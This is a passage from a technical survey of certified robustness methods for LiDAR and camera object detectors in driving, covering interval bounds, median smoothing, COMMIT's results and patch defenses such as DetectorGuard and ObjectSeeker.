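To cover perturbations, Cheng replaces every feature v at a chosen layer with the interval [v − ξ, v + ξ] and propagates these intervals to the output. This is the interval training of Gowal and colleagues, started partway through the network. The robust loss is zero only if the lower limit of the score reaches the threshold and both limits of every box value stay within tolerance. Cheng proves that if the loss is zero, the detector keeps the car, with an acceptable box, for every input whose features at that layer each differ from the recorded ones by at most ξ. The proof applies to one labeled scan at a time, so zero loss on the training set does not certify a new scan.

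### How far to enlarge a box

A box within tolerance can still be slightly too small or slightly off, and a planner that trusts it might clip the car. Cheng's first lemma gives a margin that guarantees the enlarged box contains the labeled one. Let l and w be the predicted length and width, and let L = l · 10^δ and W = w · 10^δ be the largest true values that the tolerance allows. The margins must exceed

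at each end: √(δx² + δy²) + max ½(L cos a + W sin a − l)

on each side: √(δx² + δy²) + max ½(W cos a + L sin a − w)

where δx and δy are the tolerances on the center and a runs over all heading errors that the tolerances permit. The square root covers a shifted center, and the other term covers a larger and rotated car. The lemma speaks of enlarging the length and width by these amounts, but the margin has to go on both ends and both sides. If the center is off by 10 cm, adding 10 cm to the total length gains only 5 cm at the front.

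For a predicted box of 3.9 × 1.6 m, with offsets in meters, a tolerance of 0.01 on every value allows a heading error of about 0.8° and gives margins of 7 cm at each end and 6 cm on each side. With a tolerance of 0.1 and Cheng's limit of 10° for the heading, the margins grow to 78 cm at each end and 76 cm on each side, and the box becomes 5.5 × 3.1 m. The tolerances must therefore be small for the result to be useful on a road.

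### Merging boxes instead of deleting them

This guarantee fails under ordinary NMS because it covers only the box from one output cell, and NMS may delete that box in favor of a worse one with a higher score from a neighboring cell. The guarantee would hold under ordinary NMS if the robust loss were zero at every cell around the car, since every box above the threshold would then fit, but that is a much stronger requirement.

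Cheng replaces NMS in the critical area with non-max-inclusion. The software takes the highest-scoring box, collects all boxes that strongly overlap it, and reports one box that contains the whole group. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes. Every box above the score threshold lies inside a reported box, regardless of how the boxes are ranked.

In the earlier example with two parked cars, box B covered both cars and could delete A and C if it outscored A. Under the original ranking, non-max-inclusion merges A and B into a box from 0 to 8 m and leaves C. If B outscores A, it merges all three into a box from 0 to 8 m. Both cars are inside a reported box either way. A verifier therefore only has to prove that the score of one good box stays above the threshold. It doesn't need upper bounds on rival scores, which the safe-set condition of Liu and colleagues requires.

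The drawback is larger boxes. On KITTI, Cheng found that up to 20 boxes could belong to one car, and that including them all could require a box 60% wider and 30% longer. Part of this increase may come from the prototype, which repeatedly adds 5% to the length and 10% to the width until everything fits. A car of 3.9 × 1.6 m would get a box of about 5.1 × 2.6 m. Even if that box is centered on the car, their IoU is 1/(1.3 × 1.6) = 0.48. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the car counts as having disappeared under the definition used here.

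Containment is arguably the better property for avoiding collisions. But it is too easy to satisfy on its own, because one box around the entire scene would contain every car. An extra half meter on each side of a box could also make a passable gap look blocked.

### What the preliminary evaluation found

The one robustness result in Cheng's appendix is that some ordinarily trained models already had zero robust loss with ξ = 0.001, a score threshold of 0.5 and tolerances of 0.01. The appendix doesn't give the number of scans or the accuracy after retraining. Over a full training set, zero loss would mean that the network placed every labeled car within 1 cm along each axis and raised no false alarms in the critical area. That seems implausible for an ordinary detector, so the result may cover only a few scans or cells.

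The printed code also has an error. It propagates intervals through the last three layers and correctly separates positive from negative weights in the first two. In the last layer, it passes all lower limits through to get one limit and all upper limits through to get the other, which is sound only if no weight is negative. For example, if the last layer computes h₁ − h₂ and both values lie in [0.9, 1.1], the true range is −0.2 to 0.2, but the code returns 0 for both limits. A robust loss of zero from this code is therefore not a proof. The lemmas are unaffected, and the fix is to treat the last layer like the other two.

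The printed code also applies no ReLU between these layers, although its comments mention one. Up to the final sigmoid, the layers therefore compute a single affine function. A verifier could bound that function exactly, so the experiment tested the easiest part of the network.

### From meters to feature values

The main objection to this approach is that ξ is not a distance. A tolerance of 0.001 would cover some errors, such as rounding the features at that layer to 16-bit floating-point numbers, as long as the features stay below 4. But Cheng's work does not link that tolerance to points moving by a millimeter or a centimeter, and a literature search found no such link elsewhere.

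The link may not exist for any useful distance. If points are spread evenly, 49% of them lie within 1 cm of a face of their 0.1 m cell in PIXOR. Moving one of these by 1 cm can change the density in two cells, and the backbone then spreads that change. In the earlier PointPillars example, with two points on a sill and one at the roof edge, a vertical offset shifted by 40 cm. If nothing else changed, a channel with a weight of 1 on that offset and an active ReLU would move by 0.4, which is 400 times Cheng's tolerance.

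The missing step can be written down exactly. Let g compute the features at the chosen layer from a point cloud, and let h compute the raw outputs from those features. For a perturbation set S, an end-to-end proof needs regions B, C and Z such that:

1. g(P′) lies in B for every point cloud P′ in S.
2. B lies inside C.
3. h(F′) lies in Z for every F′ in C.
4. The final filtering keeps a good box for every raw output in Z.

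A certificate for the core supplies the third condition. If C allows every feature the same tolerance ξ around its recorded value Fⱼ, and B has the limits Lⱼ and Uⱼ, the second condition becomes

Fⱼ − ξ ≤ Lⱼ and Uⱼ ≤ Fⱼ + ξ for every feature j.

One feature that breaks this is enough to break the proof.

A case with two pillars and one channel shows how that happens. Both pillars have a recorded value of 0.9. No point can enter or leave the first, and its value stays in [0.8, 1.0]. A nearby point may enter the second, and the must/may bound gives [0.8, 1.9]. Let the core compute the score s = F₁ + 0.2F₂ − 0.7, and suppose the detector reports the car if s > 0. The recorded score is 0.38. With the same tolerance ξ on both pillars, the lowest score is 0.38 − 1.2ξ, so the core can be certified for any ξ below about 0.32. But the second pillar can rise by 1.0, so B does not fit inside C, and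 the bound and the certificate, though both correct, do not together prove that the detector still reports the car.

Verifying the core on B itself solves the problem here. The lowest score over B is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.26, which proves the property. The large increase that B allows in the second pillar cannot lower the score because that pillar's weight is positive.

With s = F₁ − 0.4F₂ − 0.16, the recorded score is again 0.38, but the lowest score over B is 0.8 − 0.76 − 0.16 = −0.12. The proof still fails if we split on whether the point enters. The score is at least 0.24 when the point stays out, but when it enters, F₂ can reach 1.9 and the lower bound is still −0.12. Unless the feature bounds are loose, the detector can miss this car.

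Existing tools could run this kind of check, since the contest's format allows a separate interval for every input. One could compute must/may bounds for all pillars near a car and pass them to α,β-CROWN along with the backbone. The search found no attempt to do this. A certificate for one B is less reusable than one for a generous C, but the verifier is more likely to obtain it.

The choice of layer also affects how hard g is to bound. Cheng's intervals start so late that g includes the voxelization, the entire backbone and part of the header, so bounding g would mean bounding nearly the whole detector. Starting at PIXOR's density grid would make g much simpler, with no pillar mean to bound. If the density is a plain count, its lower limit is the number of must-points in the cell, and its upper limit is that number plus the number of may-points. The core would then contain the whole convolutional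 network, which makes the proof for the core harder but leaves it in a form that verifiers accept.

### Limiting how fast the core can change

Another way to make the core easier to certify is to build it with a small Lipschitz constant. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does this for the image detector SSD. It constrains the convolutions so that they cannot increase the L2 norm of a change in their input. It also replaces ReLU with an operation that sorts values within small groups, and most max-pooling with pooling that takes the L2 norm. One overlapping max-pooling layer remains and can enlarge a change by a factor of up to 3. The layers that compute the boxes have no such limit, and NMS is unchanged.

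The attacks on the detectors made changes of length 1 to KITTI's camera images. Spread evenly over an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, such a change shifts each color value by about a seventh of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. SLipSSD is a variant with a looser limit.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on box positions | Attack to make objects vanish |
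|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| SLipSSD | 80.0% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| LipSSD | 76.8% | 70.4% | 75.9% |

The gain comes with little loss of accuracy here but a large loss on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, where LipSSD's precision without an attack fell from 78.7% to 56.6%. Training took about twice as long. The results cover only particular attacks, and Lébé and colleagues claim no certificate, though they consider such limits a promising route to certified detectors. Because the box layers are unconstrained, a proof from the limit alone could cover the scores but not the box positions.

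For a LiDAR detector, a limit on the core leaves the jump before it in place. If the core has the constant K, then

|s(P′) − s(P)| ≤ K · ‖g(P′) − g(P)‖

where s is a raw score and g now computes the feature grid. Suppose a pillar contains a single point, whose feature vector has length 2, and the point crosses into an empty pillar. Even if the vector itself stays the same, one pillar loses it and the other gains it, so the grid changes by √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. This holds whether the point moved by 1 cm or by a thousandth of that. A score of 0.9 is 2.2 above a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scale, so K would have to be below 0.78 to certify this one crossing. For 70 such points in separate pairs of pillars, the grid changes by 23.7 and K would have to be below 0.093. A network that insensitive would probably struggle to tell cars from background.

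The limit becomes more useful if the detector assigns points to pillars smoothly. Moving the same point by 1 cm along the line between the two pillar centers then shifts a sixteenth of its weight from one pillar to the other. If its feature vector stays the same, the grid changes by 0.18 instead of 2.83, and the change shrinks in proportion to the movement.

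## Smoothing the whole pipeline with random noise

A detector's output can jump when a point crosses a cell border, but with random noise added to the input, the probability of each output changes gradually. Suppose the software adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 cm to every coordinate before voxelization. A point 5 mm to the left of a border then lands to the right of it in 49.2% of runs, compared with 50.8% for a point 5 mm to the right. Moving the point 1 cm across the border therefore changes this probability by only 1.6 percentage points.

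Median smoothing uses this effect by running the original detector on many noisy copies of a scan and reporting the median of each output value. The proof relies only on the outputs of these runs, so it requires no bounds on internal steps. Voxelization, the caps, sparse convolutions and NMS can stay as they are, and network size affects only the running time.

Unlike the sampling guarantee in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, a smoothing certificate covers every change up to a given size. The certificate is probabilistic only because the software estimates percentiles from a limited number of runs.

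### The percentile bound

Let f(x) be one output for the scan x, such as the score of a car, and let G be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate. An attacker changes the scan by δ. The size of the change is the joint distance

‖δ‖ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

where dᵢ is how far point i moves. Suppose this distance is at most ε.

Pick any threshold t and let p be the probability that f(x + G) ≤ t. The noisy scans with an output of at most t form a region in the space of all scans, possibly a very ragged one. Among all regions with probability p, the one whose probability changes most when the center of the noise moves by δ is a half-space with its flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the new probability must lie between

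Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)  and  Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. This holds for any f, with or without jumps.

Let t be the percentile Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs for the original scan. After the change, the probability of an output at or below t is still at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 50%, so the new median is at most t. The same argument gives a lower bound, so the median for any changed scan lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs for the original scan. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed median smoothing and proved this bound.

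For example, if a car scores at least 0.5 in 97% of noisy copies, its median score stays at or above 0.5 for any ε up to 1.88σ. With σ = 0.25 m, that is a joint distance of 0.47 m.

Smoothing with the mean would give loose bounds on box positions. Suppose a position can lie anywhere from 0 to 70.4 m and every noisy copy puts the car at exactly 35.2 m. At ε/σ = 1.44, the general bound for the mean still runs from about 5 to 65 m, because it uses only the mean and the range of possible values. The two percentiles that bound the median are both 35.2 m, so the median cannot move.

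The software sorts the sampled outputs and picks values slightly further out than the percentiles it needs. The number of samples below a true percentile follows a binomial distribution, which determines how much further out to go. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples with ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so they needed the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Those correspond to about the 150th and 1,850th values, but 99.999% confidence requires roughly the 100th and 1,900th.

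### Lining up a variable number of boxes

A percentile makes sense only if every run returns the same quantity, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position, pad the end of the list with infinity, and then take percentiles separately for each place in the list. They treat the class as another number and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds agree.

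With sorting alone, one unreliable detection can loosen the certificates for all the cars. Suppose three cars stand 10, 20 and 30 m ahead, and the detector misses the nearest one in 10% of noisy copies. In those copies the car at 20 m takes first place, the car at 30 m takes second, and third place holds infinity. The 92.5th percentile for first place is then 20 m, so the certified position of the first car runs from 10 to 20 m. The second runs from 20 to 30 m and the third from 30 m to infinity.

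To limit the damage, Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes separately for each class and for each cell of a 3 × 3 grid over the image. Separating by class would help less in a driving scene, where many of the boxes are cars. A car near the edge of a grid cell can also fall into different groups in different copies.

They also put a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise, in front of the detector. The proof treats the denoiser as part of f, so the denoiser needs no analysis. To certify the overlap, they compare the same 16 extreme boxes that IBP IoU uses and take the worst.

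The experiments tested YOLOv3 on 5,000 everyday photographs. Certified precision is a lower limit on average precision under any change up to ε. Both columns use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Average precision | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 without smoothing | 48.66% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted by position | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, also grouped by class and area | 32.04% | 4.18% |
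| As above, but without the denoiser | 9.49% | 0.44% |

This was the first certified defense for object detectors, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers were far too low for practical use. The certified change was also tiny. A distance of 0.36, spread evenly over a color image of 416 × 416 pixels, shifts each value by about an eighth of one brightness step.

An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that their bound was probably loose. The attack estimated each of its 20 steps from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further. Still, grouping the boxes more than tripled the certified precision without changing the percentile bound, which suggests that much of the loss came from misaligned lists of boxes.

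### One car that turns or shifts

*COMMIT* applies median smoothing to the LiDAR detector SECOND and to systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. It avoids most of the alignment problem by considering only the car directly in front. Either that car turns by up to 30° in each direction or its distance varies from 10 to 15 m.

A single smoothing bound could not cover the whole range. In a 30° turn, a point 2 m from the axis moves about 1 m. For 300 such points, the joint distance is 18 m, or 72 standard deviations at σ = 0.25 m. *COMMIT* therefore divides the range into steps, samples noisy copies at each step, and uses the bound only to cover the gaps. Between angles 0.1° apart, each point moves 3.5 mm and the joint distance is 6 cm, or 0.24 standard deviations, so the 40th percentile of the score is enough to cover the gap.

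With two sensors, the lower percentile becomes

q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

where Mₓ is the largest distance between the image for any permitted position of the car and the image for the nearest sampled position, and σₓ is the noise on the image. Mₚ and σₚ are the same quantities for the point cloud. Pixel values and meters have different units, so it makes sense to choose the two noise levels separately. The proof rescales the point cloud by σₓ/σₚ, after which one noise level fits both inputs and the ordinary bound applies. The experiments nevertheless used the same number for both sensors: 0.25 for turns and 0.5 for shifts.

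To compute Mₓ and Mₚ, *COMMIT* assumes that within a small enough step, no two inputs differ by more than the two at the ends of the step. This partition assumption is easy to prove for a fixed set of points that rotates rigidly, because a point at distance r from the axis moves 2r sin(θ/2) when the car turns by θ, and this distance grows with θ up to 180°.

For camera images, *COMMIT* describes the assumption as hard to prove and supports it with measurements on random pairs of simulated images. The assumption would be equally doubtful for a fresh LiDAR scan at each angle. A laser beam could hit the car at the angles on both ends of a step but miss its edge at an angle in between, returning a point from a wall 20 m behind.

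### An overlap bound for rotated boxes

Smoothing gives *COMMIT* an interval for each of the seven box values, including the heading. It then bounds the IoU with the true box by

IoU ≥ h₁(a − e) / (V + HA − h₂(A − E)).

V is the volume of the true box. The area a is the smallest permitted length times the smallest permitted width, and A is the largest permitted length times the largest permitted width. H is the largest permitted height. The smallest vertical overlap with the true box is h₁ for the lowest permitted box and h₂ for the tallest.

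The excess area e accounts for rotation. For each corner of the smallest footprint, an upright rectangle encloses all the positions that corner can reach. A convex outline around the four rectangles then contains every possible footprint of that size. If an area e of this outline lies outside the true footprint, then no predicted footprint of that size can have more than e outside the true one, so at least a − e must overlap it. E is the corresponding area for the largest footprint.

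The bound is sound but loose. For a 3.9 × 1.6 m car parallel to the axes and a predicted box that is correct except for a heading error of up to 5° either way, the outline measures 4.02 × 1.93 m, or 7.78 m². This gives e = 1.54 m² and an IoU of at least 0.60, which is slightly worse than the 0.63 from the inscribed rectangle described earlier and well below the true minimum of 0.89. The bound drops below 0.7 once the heading may be off by 3.6° and below 0.5 at 6.8°.

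Headings also need care because *COMMIT* measures them from 0 to 360°. If the detector predicts 1° for some noisy copies and 359° for others, the percentiles span almost the full circle, even though the headings differ by only 2°. Measuring each heading relative to the prediction for the original scan would avoid this.

The half-space argument could also handle the property without sorted lists or a bound for rotated boxes. If a noisy run returns a box of the right class with enough overlap with probability p, then for any scan changed by at most ε, that probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). But this proves only that a good box appears in a certain share of runs, and the car still needs a rule for deciding which boxes to report.

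### What COMMIT certified

The tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with 62 scenarios for turns and 62 for shifts. The scenarios vary the place, the surroundings and the color of the car. Color does not affect the 3D points, and there are only 38 combinations of place and surroundings, so SECOND's results are based on fewer distinct scenes than the number of scenarios.

For turns, *COMMIT* ran 1,000 noisy copies for each of 600 steps of 0.1°, or 600,000 runs per scenario. For shifts, it ran 1,000 for each of 500 steps of 1 cm. If the stated 95% confidence applies to each scenario separately, about three of 62 certificates could be wrong on average.

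In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of scenarios with a certified confidence score of at least 0.8. The second is the share with a certified IoU of at least 0.5, which *COMMIT* labels AP@50. MonoCon uses only a camera, and the last three systems use both sensors.

| System | Turns up to 20° | Turns up to 30° | 10 to 11 m ahead | 10 to 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
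| MonoCon | 75.8% / 0% | 75.8% / 0% | 64.5% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 0% |
| CLOCs | 50.0% / 69.4% | 50.0% / 53.2% | 67.7% / 79.0% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 54.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MVX-Net | 100% / 0% | 99.7% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 85.5% / 0% |

These figures come from the version presented at AAAI 2025, which adds MVX-Net. SECOND's results are the same as in the 2024 version.

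The new entry that gives MVX-Net a certified detection rate of 99.71% for turns up to 30° cannot be right. A certified rate is a lower limit on the rate measured under attack, and MVX-Net detected the car in only 93.55% of scenarios when attacked. The 99.71% figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 62.

SECOND's certified detection rate of 0% reflects the high score threshold of 0.8. Even without smoothing, its score fell below 0.8 at some angle within 10° in about 81% of scenarios. At a threshold of 0.5, smoothed SECOND has a certified detection rate of 100% for turns up to 25°. For turns up to 20°, its score and IoU are both certified to be at least 0.5 in every scenario. Subject to the partition assumption and the stated confidence, this comes close to proving that the whole pipeline, from points to boxes, does not lose the car.

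For shifts, no scenario passes at a score threshold of 0.5, and none has a certified IoU of 0.5. Yet smoothed SECOND kept an IoU above 0.5 in every scenario in the tests at 10 to 11 m. The rotated-box bound may account for part of this gap, since it fails with only a few degrees of uncertainty in the heading.

*COMMIT* also reports that, for turns up to 30°, it can certify confident detection in all scenarios and good overlap in 53.23% of them, but none of the five systems achieves both. FocalsConv has the 100% certified detection rate but no certified overlap, while the overlap figure comes from CLOCs, which has a certified detection rate of 50%.

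### When points move independently

Splitting into steps works because one number describes the whole movement. If every point can move in its own direction, there are far too many directions to split, and a single bound has to cover everything. The joint distance then grows with the square root of the number of points. At σ = 0.25 m, the cost is as follows:

| Points that move | Distance per point | Joint distance | Standard deviations | Lower percentile |
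|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 cm | 0.17 m | 0.7 | 24% |
| 300 | 5 cm | 0.87 m | 3.5 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 1 cm | 0.55 m | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1 mm | 0.32 m | 1.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 cm | 3.2 m | 12.6 | practically 0 |

For a car with 300 points that each move 5 cm, 1,000 samples are too few for a certificate, because on average only 0.3 samples would fall below the required percentile. Using the lowest sample as the bound at 95% confidence would take about 11,000 samples, and a single missed detection among them would prevent certification. If each coordinate can change by 5 cm separately, the joint distance is 1.5 m, or six standard deviations, and the required percentile is about one in a billion.

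More computation helps very little. If the detector finds the car in all of 1,000 noisy copies, the certificate can cover at most 2.75 standard deviations, or 4.0 cm for each of 300 points. A million copies would raise the limit to 6.5 cm per point. The limit per point is also smaller for a nearby car than for a distant one, because the nearby car returns more points and they share the joint distance.

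Smoothing is more promising for small independent movements. Moving 300 points by 1 cm requires only the 24th percentile, whereas a deterministic verifier would have to handle about 70 undecided points and 2⁷⁰ assignments.

Smoothing also does well when a car shifts in two directions and turns at once. For shifts of up to 1 cm in either direction and turns of up to 1°, *COMMIT*'s step sizes give 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 combinations, while the exact treatment of border crossings gives up to 1.3 million pieces. Testing the 80 combinations with 1,000 samples each takes about 22 minutes at 62 scans per second.

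### Noise wider than a voxel

Noise this large may destroy the input. SECOND's original voxels measure 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m, so only about 5% of points stay in their voxel when σ = 0.25 m, and fewer than 1% when σ = 0.5 m. The side of a car becomes a cloud of points more than half a meter thick, and points that shared a voxel scatter over many. More voxels are then occupied, so the software may reach its voxel cap and drop some of them. The proof remains valid, but the smoothed detector may become too inaccurate to use.

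*COMMIT* addresses this by training the detectors on noisy data. The overlap results for turns show that a LiDAR detector can find one large car at close range despite this noise. They do not show whether it could still find a pedestrian, whose body is not much wider than the noise. A point-cloud denoiser might also help, since the image denoiser improved YOLOv3 so much.

Less noise would keep more points in their voxels but shrink the certified radius. With σ = 2 cm, about 81% of points would stay in their voxel. Even a certified radius of three standard deviations would then be only 6 cm of joint distance, or 3.5 mm per point if all 300 points on a car moved equally.

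Another option is to add the noise after voxelization. *FS-IQA* (2025), a method for scoring image quality, applies median smoothing to features inside a network and bounds the score for any feature change up to a set size. In a LiDAR detector, such a bound would again cover changes in feature values rather than point movements in meters. In the earlier example with 70 crossing points, the feature grid changed by 23.7 however short the movements were. To keep this change within 2.75 standard deviations, the noise on every feature would need a standard deviation of 8.6, although each point's feature vector had a length of only 2.

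### Running time and the detector in the car

The certificates in this approach apply only to the smoothed detector. They do not show that the original detector, run once on a clean scan, will find the car. A manufacturer could install the smoothed detector instead, but the car would then have to run detection on many noisy copies of every scan. One NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Detection as Regression* raised self-driving cars as a case where this speed matters, and Lébé and colleagues similarly object to the 2,000 runs per image.

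Ordinary use needs fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies of each scan and a sensor that delivers ten scans per second, the car has to process 1,000 scans per second, about 16 times as many as PointPillars can process on one graphics card. The copies are independent and can run in parallel, so this is possible but takes a lot of hardware. The 600,000 runs for a *COMMIT* turn scenario would take 2.7 hours at PointPillars' speed. Engineers can do them before deployment, but the resulting certificate applies only to the scene they tested.

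*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification of image classifiers nearly tenfold by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. This probably would not work for voxelization, because a linear approximation describes how the output changes while each point stays in its voxel, and noise of 25 cm moves nearly all points out of their voxels.

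Using few copies also weakens the guarantee, because the certificate applies to the exact median over all possible noise and the car only estimates that median. At the edge of the certified range, the proof ensures only that half of all noisy runs give a high enough score, so the median of 100 fresh copies could miss the threshold about half the time. Requiring 65% of runs to score high enough would reduce that risk to about 0.1% per scan, but would shorten the certified distance by 0.39 standard deviations of the noise.

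### Points that appear or vanish

Gaussian noise moves points but never creates or deletes them, so the bound does not cover scans with a different number of points. Treating a deleted point as one that moves far away does not help, because moving a single point 30 m is a shift of 120 standard deviations, which is too large for the bound to cover.

Randomized smoothing can combine two kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter for images with text against a continuous change to the image and a discrete change to the text at the same time. For LiDAR, one could combine Gaussian noise on the coordinates with random deletion of points, a form of the subsampling that researchers use against added points. However, the safety filter returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a detector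 would still need a way to match its boxes across noisy copies of the input.

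## Masking or splitting the point cloud, as in certified 2D detection

Gaussian noise gives no certificate once an attacker can add or delete points, but hiding part of the input can give one. Suppose the software makes several reduced copies of a scan, and one of them leaves out every point the attacker touched. That copy is identical to the one the software would have made from the clean scan, so the detector returns the same boxes for both. This holds regardless of how many points the attacker changed, how far they moved, or what jumps they would have caused in voxelization, sparse convolutions or NMS. The guarantee is deterministic and needs no bounds on the network.

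The software has no way to identify the clean copy, so it has to combine the boxes from all copies by a rule that keeps a correct box from the clean copy, whatever boxes the attacker produces in the others. Researchers have developed such rules for camera images, where the attacker can freely set every pixel in a patch, a small region such as a printed sticker. A hiding attack uses the patch to make the detector miss an object.

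### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defense of a detector against such patches. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where the image contains objects of any kind.

Each feature of the second network depends on a square of 33 × 33 pixels, so a patch of 32 × 32 pixels can affect at most 8 × 8 of an image's 48 × 48 features. The software replaces negative evidence with zero, so an attacker can at worst erase those features' evidence for an object. The software slides a window over the features, adds up the evidence inside it, and marks every location where the total exceeds a threshold. It then removes the marks inside each box from the ordinary detector. If a dense cluster of marks remains, some object has no box, and the software raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the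 ordinary detector's boxes.

When the second network misses an object that the detector finds, the system keeps the detector's box. The second network can therefore be fairly inaccurate without greatly reducing performance on clean images, where average precision fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

To certify an object in a labeled image, the software sets to zero all the features a patch can reach and recomputes the marks, repeating this for every possible patch position. If a cluster remains inside the object's box for every position, any patch will trigger an alarm or leave a box over at least part of the object.

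Xiang and Mittal tested the system with the detector set to find 80% of the objects in clean images. With YOLOv4 on KITTI's camera images, they certified 30.6% of objects against a patch far from the object, 10.9% against one close to it and 2.1% against one on top of it. They suggest that a car could return control to the driver after an alarm. But the system raised an alarm on 1.7% of clean KITTI images. At ten images per second, that would be a false alarm about every six seconds if the images were independent.

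### ObjectSeeker: hiding one side of the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaced the second network with masks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side blanked out. The detector therefore processes 120 masked images as well as the original. Any line that misses the patch yields one masked image without it, so the masks can be placed without knowing the patch's size, shape or position.

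Most objects appear in many of the masked images, so there are many duplicate boxes. The software deletes a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining masked-image boxes that largely contain one another and replaces each group with one box around all of them. On a clean image, the deletion step removes nearly all the masked-image boxes. If a patch hides an object in the original image, no original box covers that object's masked-image boxes, so the software keeps them for grouping.

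An attacker can try to delete them by creating a false box in the original image. Let m be a box from a masked image without the patch, and b* the true box. A false box that deletes m must cover more than 60% of it, so it must also cover more than this share of the true box:

(0.6 · |m| − |m \ b*|) / |b*|

Here |m| is the area of m, and |m \ b*| is the area of the part of m outside b*. If m is exactly the left half of a car, any box that deletes it covers more than 30% of the car. Grouping cannot reduce the share, because it only enlarges boxes. The object is certified if, for every patch position, some masked image without the patch gives a box whose share exceeds a chosen threshold T.

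In the main tests, T is 0 and the patch covers 1% of the image. The table compares both defenses with YOLOR as the detector. Clean recall is 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO, an 80-class set of everyday photographs.

| Images | Defense | Average precision | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
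| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker also certifies the class, which DetectorGuard cannot do. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the results on VOC when the patch was far from the object or close to it. A patch on the object is much harder to handle, partly because it can cover a small object completely. On COCO, 47.2% of the objects are smaller than the patch.

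The 121 detector runs per image take a lot of computation but can run in parallel. With ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards, the system processed 25 images per second.

Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, by combining 40 masks into 1,600 pairs. On 200 VOC images, recall was 51.7% for far patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are estimates, not proofs, because they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions.

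### How good the surviving box has to be

With T = 0, the surviving box only has to touch the object. An attacker who can create one "car" box over the whole original image deletes every masked car box, because the large box contains them all. The system then reports a car somewhere in the image, and the certificate still holds. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that oversized boxes satisfy their definition. Cheng's containment guarantee has the same weakness. This easier requirement also helps explain why the KITTI figure of 82.3% is higher than the clean recall, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

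Stricter thresholds lower the results considerably. Averaged over all values of T, certified recall on VOC was about 34.5% for far patches and 4.35% for patches on the object.

A variant of ObjectSeeker certifies the IoU itself. It treats masked boxes that stay clear of the mask separately, and deletes one only if another box overlaps it with an IoU above η = 0.8. If a masked box has an IoU of I with the true box, their bound implies that the final output contains a box with an IoU above

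I − (1 − η).

A masked box with an IoU of 0.9 therefore guarantees a final IoU above 0.7. This variant comes closest to proving that an object does not disappear. With YOLOR, it certified an IoU of 0.5 for 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against far patches.

A literature search found no later certified detector that uses masks. Recent work mostly improves the masks for classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) builds a set of masks that provably covers every patch position with less computation, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified attack detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies receive different labels. *MRCert* (2026) offers certified recovery for images that already contain a patch. A similar advance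 for detectors would be useful in driving, because ObjectSeeker's certificates require a clean, labeled image, and a car has neither a clean scan nor labels.

### Voting over subsets of points

For point clouds, the same idea appeared first in classifiers of single objects. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, draw many random subsets of k points from an object, classify each, and report the most common label. If an attacker modifies r of the n points, the share of subsets that contain at least one modified point is

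q = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The correct label can lose at most a share q of the votes, and another label can gain at most q. The result is therefore safe if the correct label leads by more than 2q.

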